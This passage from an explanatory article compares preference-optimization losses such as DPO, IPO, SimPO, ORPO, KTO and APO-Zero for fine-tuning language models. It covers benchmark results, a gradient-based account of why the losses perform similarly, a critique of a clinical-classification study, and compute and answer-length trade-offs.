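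A larger difference appeared between two types of loss. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO compare the two answers in a pair, while the other four losses score each answer separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four pairwise losses scored higher on ArenaHard than any of the other four, which scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the type made no difference, the pairwise losses would take the top four places by chance once in 70 times. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that scoring answers separately uses some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't change their ranking. The gap was small or absent on easy tasks and on the smallest model.

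The eight losses didn't include KTO by name, but one of them, APO-Zero, has the same formula, apart from a constant, as KTO with equal weights and the reference point $z_0$ fixed at zero. APO-Zero had the highest win rate on summaries (92.6%). Its ArenaHard score (17.3%) was the best of the four separate losses, though slightly below DPO's. KTO might do better with its usual reference point, as it did in the KTO paper's ablations.

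Chen and colleagues offer a reason why well-tuned losses often perform similarly. They show that for 13 losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO, each update combines the same two gradients, those of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. The loss determines only how much weight each gradient gets. The learning rate and $\beta$ also affect these weights, so tuning can remove part of the difference between losses, but not all of it, because the losses change the weights in different ways as training proceeds.

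### A case where the loss mattered more

In *From Baselines to Preferences*, Arcan (2026) used DPO, ORPO and KTO to train models to classify transcripts of clinical-style interviews by signs of anxiety and depression. Results varied widely between the three losses, more than between the other training methods in the study. Balancing the classes in the training data was decisive for some losses but not for others. Arcan concludes that the choice of preference method matters more than whether to add a preference stage.

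The model has to pick one of four labels, which is far from ordinary chat, and the dataset has only 189 interviews. The paper reports 97 positive cases of anxiety and 89 of depression in both the training set and the test set, at percentages that imply 142 interviews in each. Two separate sets of that size would need 284 interviews, so either the counts are wrong or the sets overlap. The warning about class balance is plausible, but the size of the differences needs confirmation on other data.

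KTO's lead over DPO on news summaries, in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, is another exception.

### Differences that remain

KTO can learn from single answers, which is an advantage regardless of its benchmark scores. Li's study used paired data, so it didn't test this ability.

SimPO and ORPO also save the memory a reference model would take, though this is a small part of the memory DPO needs. In Li's runs at 7 billion parameters, SimPO took about 330 minutes, DPO 360 and KTO 460. These times are rough, since at 1.5 billion parameters IPO took 26 minutes and DPO 20, even though both need the same log-probabilities.

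A reference model may help when there has been little SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and IPO did better than the other losses when the starting model had been trained on only 1% to 5% of the SFT data. With 10% of the data, most methods came within 5% of the score they reached with all of it. All the losses still needed tuning, and SimPO has $\gamma$ to set as well as $\beta$.

Methods with similar accuracy can still differ in answer length. The $\beta$ values that worked best for DPO on chat data, 0.003 to 0.01, are also in the range where DPO tends to lengthen answers most. GSM8K scores don't penalize long correct solutions, and ArenaHard's ordinary win rate doesn't correct for length, so a developer who needs short answers has to measure length separately.
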